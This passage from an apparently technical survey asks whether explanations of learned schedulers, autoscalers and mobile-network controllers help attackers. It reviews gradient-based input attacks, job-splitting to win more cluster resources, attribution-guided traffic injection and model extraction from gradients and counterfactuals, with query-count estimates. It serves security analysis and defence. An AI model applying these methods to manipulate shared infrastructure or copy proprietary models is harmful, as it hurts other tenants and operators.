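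Autoscalers can become unstable without an attacker. Khilji and colleagues simulated a simple threshold autoscaler with telemetry that arrived ten seconds late. The autoscaler added too many copies of the application before the measurements showed their effect, then removed too many for the same reason. It swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, and the load repeatedly rose to about three times what the running copies could handle. The same autoscaler kept up at delays of up to two seconds and started to fall behind at five. An attacker who knew the threshold and the delay could presumably time bursts of traffic to cause similar swings.

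The team also tested an autoscaler that follows the Kubernetes specification, and it did not swing in this way. It ignores deviations of less than 10% from its target and waits five minutes before removing copies. However, it adds copies immediately, so a short burst of traffic can leave the victim paying for idle servers after the burst has ended. These default settings are in public documentation, so an explanation that repeated them would give an attacker no new information. An operator's chosen load target and the current load are usually private, but some explanation methods disclose values of this kind.

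### Changing a job to influence a learned scheduler

A neural policy has no documented rule to look up, so attackers with access to the model usually use its gradient. For each input number, the gradient shows whether a small increase would make a given decision more or less likely, and by how much. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box method. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from many queries or compute it on a replica of the policy.

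Zhang, Wang and Zomaya (2020) applied this kind of attack to cluster scheduling in *Adversarial Attacks in a Deep Reinforcement Learning based Cluster Scheduler*. Zhang's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning and Job Scheduling in Clusters*, describes how a user can follow the gradient to alter the features or structure of their own job so that the scheduler gives it more computing resources and starts its tasks sooner. Training the scheduler on altered jobs reduced both the attack's success rate and the attacker's benefit, but the thesis abstract does not claim that it eliminated them.

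According to Zhang and colleagues, Decima receives five numbers about each stage of a job. A tenant can influence two of them, the number of tasks in the stage and the remaining running time, because both depend on how the tenant has written the job. The other three concern the workers, such as whether the free worker has just come from the same job. The attack therefore combines this influence, which every tenant has, with knowledge that normally only the developer has. Two years later, the same three researchers found their job-splitting trick by using an explanation instead of a gradient.

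*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by their target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. A tenant who splits one stage of a job in two changes the environment, and the scheduler correctly observes a job with an extra stage. An attacker who breaks into the monitoring system and reports false load figures changes the observations, so the scheduler responds to a situation that doesn't exist. An operator can catch false load figures by comparing them with a second source of measurements, but this check wouldn't flag the split job because the scheduler's observations of it are accurate.

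### Misleading the controllers of a mobile network

The most detailed published attacks on learned resource allocation come from open radio access networks. In these mobile networks, equipment and control software from different suppliers connect through shared interfaces, so an attacker has more places to interfere.

In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a learned controller that divides radio capacity among users. It had been trained on 89 hours of experiments on a large network emulator, and the test network had four base stations and 40 user devices. The controller relies partly on reports from the devices, including signal quality and requests for capacity. In the team's scenario, the attacker sends false reports from fake or hijacked devices. The attack also requires white-box knowledge of the controller.

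The team compared two ways of choosing the false values. The fast gradient sign method changes all the inputs once, by

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct or usual answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which moving each input increases this error. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every input moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, an input of 0.50 becomes either 0.51 or 0.49.

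The team's policy infiltration attack repeats such steps until the controller's output changes, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within $\epsilon$.

| Measure | No attack | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful allocations of capacity | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |
| Share of allocation attempts that succeeded | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |
| Data rate of broadband users (megabits per second) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |

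The size of the damage depends on the measure. The one-step attack barely changed the share of attempts that succeeded but cut the number of successful allocations by 22%, which implies that the controller also made fewer attempts, about 50,000 instead of 64,000. Under the repeated attack, successful allocations fell by 82%, while broadband users lost only about 30% of their data rate. The share of attempts that failed rose from 17.42% without any attack to 77.74% during the attack, an increase of about 60 percentage points, but the paper's abstract reports the 77.74% as the maximum fall in packet delivery.

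These results show that the controller is sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes in its inputs. They are weaker evidence about what fake devices could do in practice, because the published algorithm edits the input numbers directly. A real transmitter would have to produce the same values over the air, despite noise and interference.

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, assumed instead that the attacker supplies one of the third-party apps that run inside the network's control system. The app can change data in a database that all the apps share. The target is a classifier, not a resource manager. It identifies the type of interference from images of radio signals and passes the result to the base station, which switches to a different way of encoding data for one type and moves to a different frequency for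 another.

On simulated signals, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time before the attack. Repeated gradient steps reduced its accuracy to zero, even when each pixel could change by at most 4%. The one-step method, even at high strength, only reduced the classifier to guessing among the three classes. Because the attacked classifier often reported the wrong type of interference, the simulated base station changed its encoding unnecessarily, and users lost more data.

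Both teams gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, although Sapavath and colleagues note that an attack with limited information would be more realistic. Neither team reports the effect of random changes of the same size, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from knowing the model and how much from simply being able to alter its inputs. The lack of this comparison would also make it hard to measure how much an explanation helps an attacker.

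### Nine predictions about three learned controllers

Khilji and colleagues provide the broadest test of learned resource managers in computing clusters. Using simulators, they tested whether DeepRM, Decima and the container autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues cope badly with late or noisy telemetry and sudden changes in workload. Such weaknesses are a common explanation for why operators don't use reinforcement learning.

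They tested three disturbances on each system: delayed telemetry, a workload with more very long or very large jobs, and slight changes to the learned controller's inputs. They generated the input changes with the fast gradient sign method for DeepRM and Decima, and with a simpler substitute for Rossi's autoscaler, which has no neural network. For each of the nine combinations, they predicted that the learned controller would do worse than a conventional one. They wrote down these predictions, the strength of each disturbance and the statistical tests before running any of the disturbed simulations. Each comparison used 30 paired runs, in which both controllers faced the same workload, and they corrected the results for the number of tests.

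The table shows how much better the learned controller did than the conventional one. A negative number means the conventional controller did better. The rows use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a row or between the two autoscaler rows.

| Learned controller and measure | Compared with | Undisturbed | Delayed telemetry | More very large jobs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
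| DeepRM, average slowdown | Tetris*, a job-packing rule | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima, average completion time | Fixed division of workers | 3.0% ahead | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi's autoscaler, cost | Simple threshold rule | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Rossi's autoscaler, cost | Kubernetes-style autoscaler | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |

The first three rows cover the nine predictions, seven of which failed. The two that held were both for Rossi's autoscaler, one with more large jobs and one with altered inputs. In both cases, the autoscaler was already losing before the disturbance.

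The study doesn't show that learned controllers are tougher than people thought, partly because of how it scored predictions. A prediction counted as correct if the conventional controller ended up ahead, regardless of how much either controller's performance had changed. A learned controller could lose most of its lead under attack, and the prediction would still count as a failure. Khilji and colleagues themselves call the count uninformative, mainly because of what they found when they examined the conventional controllers.

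### Why the learned controllers came out ahead

Under delayed telemetry, Rossi's autoscaler led the threshold rule by 965 units but led the Kubernetes-style autoscaler by only 23, so most of the larger lead came from the threshold rule's swings. The team then tried eight configurations of the Kubernetes-style autoscaler, with different load targets and with or without the five-minute wait. The Kubernetes-style autoscaler beat Rossi's in five configurations, and Rossi's led by at most 62 units in the other three.

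Delayed telemetry also exaggerated DeepRM's lead because the test setup left Tetris* idle in 68.6% of the affected steps. When the team let Tetris* fall back on the first job that fitted, DeepRM still won, but its lead shrank by about 63%.

Decima's result is harder to dismiss because Decima also beat a stronger rule, which favours the job with the least remaining work, under all four conditions. But its advantage under delay depends on the length of the delay. When the delay was a quarter of the main setting, the fixed division of workers beat Decima in 24 of 30 runs. Decima's original publication reported a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real 25-machine cluster, but the released code can't be used to check this because it contains only a simulator and a few basic rules for comparison. The 3.0% lead in the table is the best that Khilji and colleagues could reproduce.

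Whether a controller keeps learning during operation can also reverse the result. Rossi's autoscaler normally does, but with learning turned off, its 965-unit lead under delay became a 234-unit deficit. The frozen version also performed badly on the undisturbed workload, so it wasn't a fair substitute for the original. Still, a controller that depends on learning from live traffic could also learn from traffic an attacker has shaped, which the study did not test.

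All the simulators leave out much of what makes real clusters difficult to manage, including programs that slow each other down on shared hardware and very short bursts of load. Khilji and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence is not enough to tell whether learned controllers would cope with production conditions. They partly blame publication incentives, since researchers can publish gains over any convenient baseline, even one that no operator would use.

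### Changed decisions and actual harm

The altered inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states examined but did little harm to its performance. Its lead over Tetris* fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. Tetris* still received the true state, so the drop of 0.9 reflects DeepRM's own loss, which is tiny compared with its average slowdown of 36.5. The other two systems showed the same pattern. For example, the attack changed 20.9% of the decisions by Rossi's autoscaler but added only about five units to its cost deficit.

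DeepRM may be resilient because a scheduler often has several options that are about equally good. If ten short jobs are waiting, it may hardly matter which one starts first. Khilji and colleagues tested this idea by training a version of DeepRM that could choose among only three waiting jobs instead of ten. With fewer alternatives, a changed decision should have done more harm, but they detected no increase. They also tried a version with a single visible job, which never learned to schedule competently. The reason for DeepRM's resilience is therefore still unknown, and an operator cannot tell when it would fail. At four times the original attack strength, one DeepRM simulation never finished. The team considered that strength unrealistic and did not count it in the main results.

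The attack was also fairly weak. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and is designed to change the decision, not to make the outcome as bad as possible. In Ergu and colleagues' experiment, a single step left the allocation success rate almost unchanged, while repeated steps reduced it to 22%. That experiment tested a radio controller rather than a job scheduler, and the two studies' attack strengths are not on a common scale, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a system is secure because it survives a one-step attack. An attacker could also search automatically for the workload that does the most damage.

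Outcome measures can also hide harm. The score for Rossi's autoscaler puts 90% of its weight on meeting response-time targets, 9% on resources and 1% on changes to the number or size of containers. On the undisturbed workload, the learned autoscaler made roughly 1,500 such changes per test period, while the threshold rule made 56. These changes hardly affect the score at a weight of 1%, but when the team raised the weight to 30%, the learned autoscaler's deficit became almost five times as large. An attacker who provoked constant changes could cause real trouble for an operator while barely moving the published score. Khilji and colleagues therefore want researchers to report missed targets, changes, overload peaks and the slowest response times separately.

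Tests of attacks by tenants should also report results for each tenant. Suppose one tenant alters a job so that it starts ahead of a rival's job of the same length. The attacker's slowdown falls from 5 to 2 and the rival's rises from 2 to 5. The average stays the same, so a test like the one on DeepRM would show no harm. A scheduler could therefore pass every test by Khilji and colleagues and still let one tenant take resources from another, which is the kind of advantage Zhang's thesis describes.

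## Do explanations help an attacker find the inputs that matter?

A learned controller may observe hundreds of measurements, but an attacker can usually change only a few of them. A tenant can resize their own job but not the queue ahead of it. Someone with a thousand hijacked phones can add traffic at a few base stations but not across a whole country. Such an attacker needs to know which of the inputs within reach have the most influence, and a feature attribution shows this. In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) therefore count attackers among the people who use explanations. They note that attackers read explanations much as legitimate users do, but with the opposite intention.

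The experiment closest to resource management tested attacks on forecasting models, whose predictions help an operator decide how much capacity to provide. The other experiments in this section tested attacks on agents that play games or drive simulated cars.

### Ranking base stations by their influence on a forecast

Mobile operators forecast the traffic at their base stations to decide how much capacity to give each one. A forecast that is too high wastes capacity, and one that is too low slows customers' connections. Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *DEEXP*, tested whether attributions can identify the stations where extra traffic would distort the forecast most. Their tool, DeExp, first appeared in *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting* (2023). The 2025 paper adds more explanation methods and checks them against an exhaustive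 search.

The team used two sets of real traffic records. One, from 2014, covers 1,728 base stations and includes the city of Milan. The other, from 2019, covers more than 400 stations in a large European city. Both give the traffic every ten minutes for small square cells, which the team treats as stations. In each city, the team picked an area of 21 by 21 cells and trained two neural networks for each cell, for a total of 1,764 networks. One predicts traffic, and the other predicts how much capacity to reserve, with a heavier penalty for reserving too little than too much. Each network uses the last three measurements from a block of five by five cells to predict the next value for the middle cell.

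An attribution method applied to one of these forecasts produces 75 scores, one for each of the 25 stations at each of the three times. DeExp keeps only the 25 scores for the most recent time, on the assumption that the latest traffic matters most, and ranks the stations by them. The scores can come from any of several existing methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts with the forecast and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer:

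$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the score of unit $j$ in one layer, $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer before it, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them. If a unit has a score of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive scores of 7.5 and 2.5. This repeats layer by layer until the stations receive scores. The team also adapted Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. Their version multiplies each value in the network's first layer by its gradient and maps the results back to the stations.

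A station that dominates one forecast may hardly matter some hours later, so DeExp has to rank the stations again for every forecast.

### How much damage the ranking made possible

The attacker in these tests can add traffic but not remove it, because removing it would require jamming radio signals. The attacker adds traffic at the station with the highest score to push a forecast too high, or at the station with the lowest score to push it too low, so that customers run short of capacity. Adding traffic there probably lowers the forecast because the lowest scores belong to stations whose traffic pulls it down.

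The team compared this with picking a station at random and with an exhaustive search, which tries all 25 stations and keeps the most damaging one. They also ran the fast gradient sign method, modified to only add traffic. This method spreads its traffic over many stations. The other attacks add the same total to a single station, so if the gradient method adds one unit at each of 15 stations, they add 15 units at one.

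With small amounts of added traffic in Milan, Grad-CAM's three highest-ranked stations almost always included the one that the exhaustive search found most damaging for pushing forecasts too high. Three stations picked at random would include it 12% of the time. The match worsened as more traffic was added, and relevance propagation did slightly better than Grad-CAM at the largest amount.

Aiming for the busiest station would not have helped an attacker who lacked the ranking, at least for causing shortages. The correlation between a station's traffic rank and its rank in the exhaustive search averaged between −0.06 and 0.01, depending on the city and the forecaster.

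The attacks could seriously damage some forecasts. When the team added up to 10% of the average traffic at stations chosen with Grad-CAM, the prediction error rose by as much as 50% and 100% (the paper doesn't say which setting each figure belongs to). With about 20% added, the error rose by as much as 250%, to three and a half times its original size. These are the highest values across both cities and both kinds of forecaster, and they describe only the worst-affected tenth of forecasters, so a typical forecaster's error rose less.

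According to the paper's introduction, attacking only the most relevant station does more harm than standard attacks that know the model's weights. The detailed results contradict this as a general claim, because the fast gradient sign method and the exhaustive search caused the highest average error in every setting. The single-station attack did better than the fast gradient sign method only at causing shortages, for which it targets the station with the lowest score. The fast gradient sign method is a poor comparison for shortages because it adds traffic at many stations at once. This makes the forecaster reserve more capacity, so the method caused very few shortages and sometimes reduced them.

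The other two attribution methods in the test, SHAP and LIME, chose stations no better than chance. They need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider who could query the forecaster could run them. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did work, but they need the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can also run the fast gradient sign method, which did more damage overall but requires access to many stations at once. DeExp's ranking would therefore be most useful to an attacker who can reach only a few stations and gets the ranking from someone who has the model.

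The study doesn't directly test an attacker who sees the ranking. In its scenario, the attacker hits an influential station by luck. Comparing a ranked station with a random one still gives some idea of how much the ranking would help, but random choice is a weak baseline. A sensible attacker who wanted to distort one station's forecast might start by adding traffic at that station, and none of the 13 strategies in the study does this consistently. The attacker would also need a new ranking every ten minutes and enough devices near whichever station ranked first. The team measured forecast errors but did not connect the forecasters to a program that allocates capacity, so it is unclear how much the errors would affect customers.

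### Choosing which observations to change

Researchers have also used attributions to attack agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a team of agents in the video game StarCraft II by altering the list of 96 numbers that one agent observed. This is roughly like a group of controllers each managing part of a data centre, with an intruder in one controller's monitoring system.

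The attack has two steps. The attacker first trains a policy of their own to learn which action by the victim would hurt the team most at each moment. This needs only black-box access. The attacker then changes the victim's observations until the victim prefers that action. To decide which numbers to change, the attacker computes a saliency map from the victim's gradients. The map gives each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$ a score. With $T$ for the pair's effect on the value of the target action and $O$ for its effect on all other actions combined, the score is

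$$S_{ij}=\begin{cases}-T\cdot O & \text{if } T\cdot O\le 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lin and colleagues scored pairs of inputs because single inputs tended to move all the actions' values in the same direction. More health, for example, raises the value of every action. If raising both inputs in a pair adds 0.4 to the target action's value and takes 0.3 away from the others, the pair scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If raising them increases every action's value, the pair scores zero, because the victim's preference may not change.

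The attack reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to zero and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. The best variant that followed the gradient without a saliency map left a win rate of 7.33% and a reward of 11.63. The map seems to have helped a little, though part of the difference may come from how each variant chose its target actions. There was little room left for improvement in any case. Making the victim act at random reduced the team's result to 3.4% (apparently also a win rate), whereas the plain fast gradient sign method left it at 28.7%.

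The attacker computed this saliency map from the victim's weights, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much an explanation that an operator publishes would help an attacker. It does show that the same kind of output can be used in an attack with almost no change.

The result also depends on how the team was trained. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) altered the observations of teams trained by two methods that had both won every game on two StarCraft maps. One team's win rate fell to 9.38% on the first map and zero on the second. The other team, whose individual agents had the same network structure, still won 65.62% and 31.25% of its games. An operator therefore can't use one controller's performance to judge whether a similar one is safe.

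### Choosing when to interfere

Some explanations identify the moments that decide the outcome instead of the inputs that decide an action. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a method for agents that play games. It trains a model on recorded games to predict the final result as a weighted sum of one number per time step. A step with a large weight had a large influence on the result. The method needs only a record of states, actions and rewards, so an attacker who can watch enough games could build the explanation without the agent owner's help.

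To test whether the explanation reveals weaknesses, the team analysed 2,000 games the agent had won and picked the 30 time steps that most often mattered. They then played 500 new games, forcing the agent to act at random at those steps. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points in the table-tennis game Pong, and by 35 and 43 points in two games between simulated humanoids.

The team ran the same attack with time steps chosen by four other explanation methods. In Pong, the best of these lowered the win rate by 30 points, less than half as much as EDGE. In the two humanoid games, the best alternatives lowered it by 34 and 41 points, too close to EDGE's results to show a clear difference. As with the attacks on mobile networks, the main comparison has no random baseline, which here would be 30 randomly chosen steps, so it is unknown how much the attack gains from picking the right steps.

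Guo and colleagues also used EDGE for defence. They looked for better actions at the critical steps of lost games and let the agent reuse them, but this raised its win rate by only one to three points. Their other repair was for a humanoid agent that kept losing to an opponent that fell to the ground to confuse it. They hid the opponent from the agent at the moments EDGE identified as critical, and the agent's win rate rose by 35 points.

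Cheng and colleagues describe several later methods for finding critical moments. One, StateMask, trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this hardly affects the reward. The remaining moments are the important ones. Cheng and colleagues also note that methods that learn from recordings, such as EDGE, can't reliably judge situations missing from those recordings. An attacker who relied on recordings of a scheduler's quiet weeks might learn little about how it behaves under overload.

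Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, made the missing comparison with random moments. They trained a selector to find a limited number of states in which a random action would hurt the victim most. They then forced random actions either in those states or in an equal number of randomly chosen ones, across three humanoid games and three driving simulations.

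| Environment | Victim's failure rate, undisturbed | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| Getting past a blocker | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Penalty kicks | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaving a motorway | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Reacting to a car that cuts in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Disturbing random states raised the failure rate by only three to six points. Disturbing the critical states instead raised it by another 20 to 32 points, so most of the attack's effect came from knowing which states to disturb.

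A tenant can influence a scheduler only by submitting work, however, and cannot force it to act at random. The main attack by Jiang and colleagues is closer to this situation, because the attacker is another player in the same game and can influence the victim only through its own moves. When the team trained such attackers further with a bonus for exploiting critical states, the attackers' success rate rose by three to eight points, though some of that increase may come from the extra training alone. This result isn't strictly comparable with the effect of forcing random actions, but the contrast suggests that knowing when a system is vulnerable helps an attacker far less if they can influence it only indirectly.

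The attacker in this study found the critical states without the victim's weights or an explanation from the victim's owner, though it could see everything the victim observed. Other attackers also time their attacks without explanations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes recent attacks that alter an agent's inputs over successive time steps based on future rewards. For attackers with this much access, a published explanation would mainly save training time.

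### A scheduler with a fast queue

A brief search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that measures how much more an attacker gains from having an explanation of a learned scheduler. The closest work is still the job-splitting trick by Zhang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues report that research on attacking and defending reinforcement learning has mostly focused on robustness and paid little attention to interpretability, which may explain the gap. Such an experiment could use existing systems, such as the learned controller in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025), which produces its own explanations and performs nearly as well as the best neural network in the paper's comparison.

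A made-up example shows what such a test would have to measure. Suppose a learned scheduler sends some jobs to a fast queue, and an operator publishes a surrogate according to which jobs of at most 4 cores and 10 minutes enter that queue. A tenant has a job that needs 16 cores for 40 minutes, or 640 core-minutes, and can be divided freely. The largest qualifying piece uses 40 core-minutes, so the tenant splits the job into 16 such pieces. If the wait is an hour in the normal queue and two minutes in the fast queue, the job finishes after 42 minutes instead of 100, even if only four pieces run at a time.

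Without the explanation, the tenant still knows that cores and minutes are the features that matter and that tiny jobs qualify. Each threshold could be any whole number from 1 to 64. The tenant submits a test job of 33 cores for one minute, and it enters the slow queue, so the core threshold must be between 1 and 32. Tests with 17, 9 and 5 cores also fail, while tests with 3 and 4 cores succeed, so the limit is 4. Six more tests, using single-core jobs of 33, 17, 9, 13, 11 and 10 minutes, find the other limit. This takes 12 yes-or-no probes in total. No method can guarantee finding both thresholds in fewer, because there are $64\times 64=2^{12}$ possible pairs and no probe is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of those that remain.

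Even if every test job runs for its full length, the probes use 164 core-minutes, about a quarter of what the real job needs.

If the tenant can afford only $b$ probes and must then guess, the marginal gain from the explanation is

$$1-\frac{2^{b}}{2^{12}}\quad\text{for } b\le 12,\qquad 0\quad\text{for } b>12$$

This assumes that all pairs are initially equally likely and that only finding the exact pair counts as success. With 6 probes, the tenant without the explanation succeeds in one case out of 64, so the explanation adds about 98 percentage points to the success rate. With 10 probes it adds 75 points, and with 12 it only saves effort. Experiments that allowed 6 and 12 probes would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

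How much exact thresholds help also depends on what counts as success. The tenant could skip the probes and still get all the work through the fast queue by splitting it into 640 pieces of one core and one minute each, since tiny jobs are known to qualify. Knowing the exact thresholds only reduces the number of pieces from 640 to 16, which is useful if every piece takes time to start but makes little difference otherwise.

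The explanation is more useful when the search is harder. The table lists how many probes the tenant would need without the explanation in some other situations.

| Situation | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| Two known features, reliable answers | 12 |
| The same two features hidden among 40 | About 24 |
| Twenty known features, each with a threshold | 120 |
| Two known features, one answer in five wrong | 180 |
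| Two known features, two answers in five wrong | About 2,000 |
| Five features with narrow accepted ranges, no qualifying job known | About a million on average, just to find one job that qualifies |

Irrelevant features add little work for the tenant. The tenant starts with a tiny job that qualifies and raises half of the 40 features to their maximum. If the job still qualifies, none of those features matters. If it doesn't, at least one of them does, and the tenant halves that group again. Finding each of the two relevant features takes up to six probes, and finding the thresholds takes another 12. Twenty relevant features would take more probes, but the number grows only in proportion to the number of thresholds, because the tenant can raise one feature at a time and keep the others low.

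This method needs a qualifying job to start from. Suppose instead that the scheduler accepts only 4 of the 64 values for each feature, somewhere in the middle of the range, and requires all five features to be right at once. A random job then qualifies with probability $(1/16)^5$, or about one in a million. The tenant learns almost nothing from a failed probe, since they can't tell which feature was wrong. A single counterfactual explanation, or even one example of a job that entered the fast queue, would remove most of this difficulty.

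Noise also raises the number of probes. Tenants often can't see which queue a job entered and have to infer it from the waiting time, but even a job in the fast queue may wait a long time on a busy day. If one answer in five is wrong, the tenant can repeat each probe 15 times and take the majority answer. All 12 conclusions are then correct with a probability of about 95%. A more efficient scheme would need fewer probes, but information theory sets a minimum of about 40 in total for the same reliability. As the error rate approaches one half, the answers become worthless and the number of probes needed grows without limit.

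An explanation can help an attacker even when it is wrong. If the real limit is 3 cores but the surrogate's limit is 4, all 16 of the tenant's pieces go to the slow queue. The tenant would notice this after one test job and could then search near 4, which takes fewer probes than searching the full range.

Besides taking computing time, probes can expose the attacker. Suppose each probe carries a 2% chance that the operator notices and blocks the account. A tenant who needs 12 probes completes them undetected 78% of the time, so an explanation that makes them unnecessary raises the chance of success by about 22 points. A tenant who needs 180 probes completes them undetected less than 3% of the time, so nearly all of the chance of success comes from having the explanation.

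Sometimes an attacker can't repeat a probe under the same conditions. The exhaustive search in the DeExp study tried 25 stations for every forecast, which is easy offline. In a live network, the attacker can't try a second station under the same conditions, and by the next forecast another station may be the most influential. Retraining limits the probing of a scheduler in a similar way. If a tenant can run one test a day and the operator retrains the policy every month, a search that needs 12 probes leaves more than two weeks to use the result, but one that needs 180 can't finish before the policy changes. A published surrogate would give the tenant the new thresholds each month if the operator kept it up to date.

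## Can explanations be used to copy a policy or learn about other tenants?

An explanation of a learned controller's decisions might reveal the policy itself, the workload traces used in training, or the current load. The traces may contain records of jobs that tenants ran months ago, while the current load shows what tenants are doing now. Very little of the evidence on any of these leaks comes from computing infrastructure.

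| Secret | Who loses if it leaks | Where researchers have tested the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The developer | Classifiers, with explanations; game-playing agents and controllers of physical systems, without them |
| Training traces | Tenants whose past jobs are in the traces | Classifiers of images, brain signals and credit records |
| Current load | Tenants with jobs on the system now | Prediction services for tabular data; one model of network software |

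### Copying a linear rule

The simplest policy to copy is one that scores each job with a weighted sum:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

Here $x$ is the list of the job's $d$ features, $w$ holds one weight per feature, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a scheduler starts at 40 points and subtracts 3 for each core and 0.5 for each minute. A job with 4 cores and 10 minutes then scores 23. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, $(-3,-0.5)$, for every job. If the scheduler returns both the score and the gradient, an attacker can recover the scoring function from a single answer by reading $w$ from the gradient and calculating $b=f(x)-w\cdot x=23+12+5=40$.

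Without the gradient, there are $d+1$ unknown numbers and each score gives one equation, so the attacker needs $d+1$ independent test jobs. In the example, the attacker needs two more jobs. A job with 5 cores and 10 minutes scores 20, and one with 4 cores and 11 minutes scores 22.5, so the weights must be −3 and −0.5. With 40 features, the attacker needs 41 jobs instead of one, which is more work but still feasible. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services returned enough information, such as confidence values, for outsiders to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently.

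Most tenants see neither scores nor gradients, only whether their job started. Suppose a job starts when its score is above zero. Doubling $w$ and $b$ would not change any decision, so the attacker can't recover their actual size, but doesn't need it to predict what the scheduler will do. Because each test gives only a yes or a no, the attacker has to search for the boundary between starting and waiting. The attacker takes one job that starts and one that waits, tests the job halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. Ten tests narrow the gap about a thousandfold, which gives a point almost exactly on the boundary. Fixing the whole boundary takes $d$ independent points, or roughly $10d$ tests, which is 20 for two features and 400 for forty. This assumes that the boundary stays put, which it won't if the policy also responds to other tenants' jobs.

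A counterfactual explanation can replace the halving, because the input it names, if it is a close one, lies just across the boundary. If it is the nearest point with a different decision, in ordinary straight-line distance, it reveals even more. For a job $x$ and its counterfactual $c$,

$$c-x=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The step from $x$ to $c$ points along $w$, so one answer reveals the relative size of all the weights, and the position of $c$ then determines $b$. People usually prefer counterfactuals that change only one or two features, such as "with two fewer cores". Each of these gives the attacker one point on the boundary but not the direction of $w$.

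### Networks made of linear pieces

Many neural networks are piecewise linear because their units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Within a region of inputs where the same units are active, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When an input crosses into a neighbouring region, one unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps by that unit's contribution.

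*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses gradients to copy a network with one hidden layer. For example, the network $f(x)=3\max(x_1,0)+2\max(x_2,0)$ has gradient $(3,2)$ at the point $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$ at $(1,-1)$. The difference, $(0,2)$, is the second unit's contribution to the gradient. The attack uses binary search along a random line to find the places where the gradient changes, until it has found every unit. The difference doesn't show on which side of the boundary a unit is active, so the attack then determines this by solving a set of equations based on the network's scores.

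The attack needs on the order of $h\log h$ queries for a network with $h$ hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs $d$. Any attack that uses only scores needs on the order of $dh$ queries. For 100 inputs and 20 hidden units, that is about 60 queries against 2,000, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent and does not extend to deeper networks.

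Withholding gradients makes a policy harder to copy but does not prevent copying. *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proved that an attacker can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from its scores, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

### A surrogate is already a copy

Anyone who obtains a published surrogate already has a copy of the policy and doesn't need to attack the system to get one. The surrogate's fidelity determines how well it predicts individual decisions. For someone who only wants a working controller without paying to train one, the surrogate can be more useful than its fidelity suggests. The Metis trees, for example, performed nearly as well as the neural networks they imitated. The attacker sends no queries that the operator could count or limit, and the operator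 can't withdraw the surrogate once it is public.

### Tests on classifiers

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was the first study to copy models from counterfactuals. Its main target was a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker sent in people's details, received a prediction and a counterfactual for each, and trained a new network on both. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the target on about 94 to 95% of test cases if the attacker had realistic records to send, about 93% if the attacker knew only how common each value of each attribute was, and about 84 to 86% if the attacker had neither.

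An ordinary attack without counterfactuals reached only 81%, despite using 8,059 realistic records. However, the copy it produced may simply have predicted a low income for everyone. It predicted people's actual incomes with 76.06% accuracy, and about 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. The study's credit card data shows a similar match, where the copy made without counterfactuals was 77.86% accurate and about 78% of customers did not default. The counterfactuals clearly worked, but a competent attacker without them would probably have done much better than this ordinary attack.

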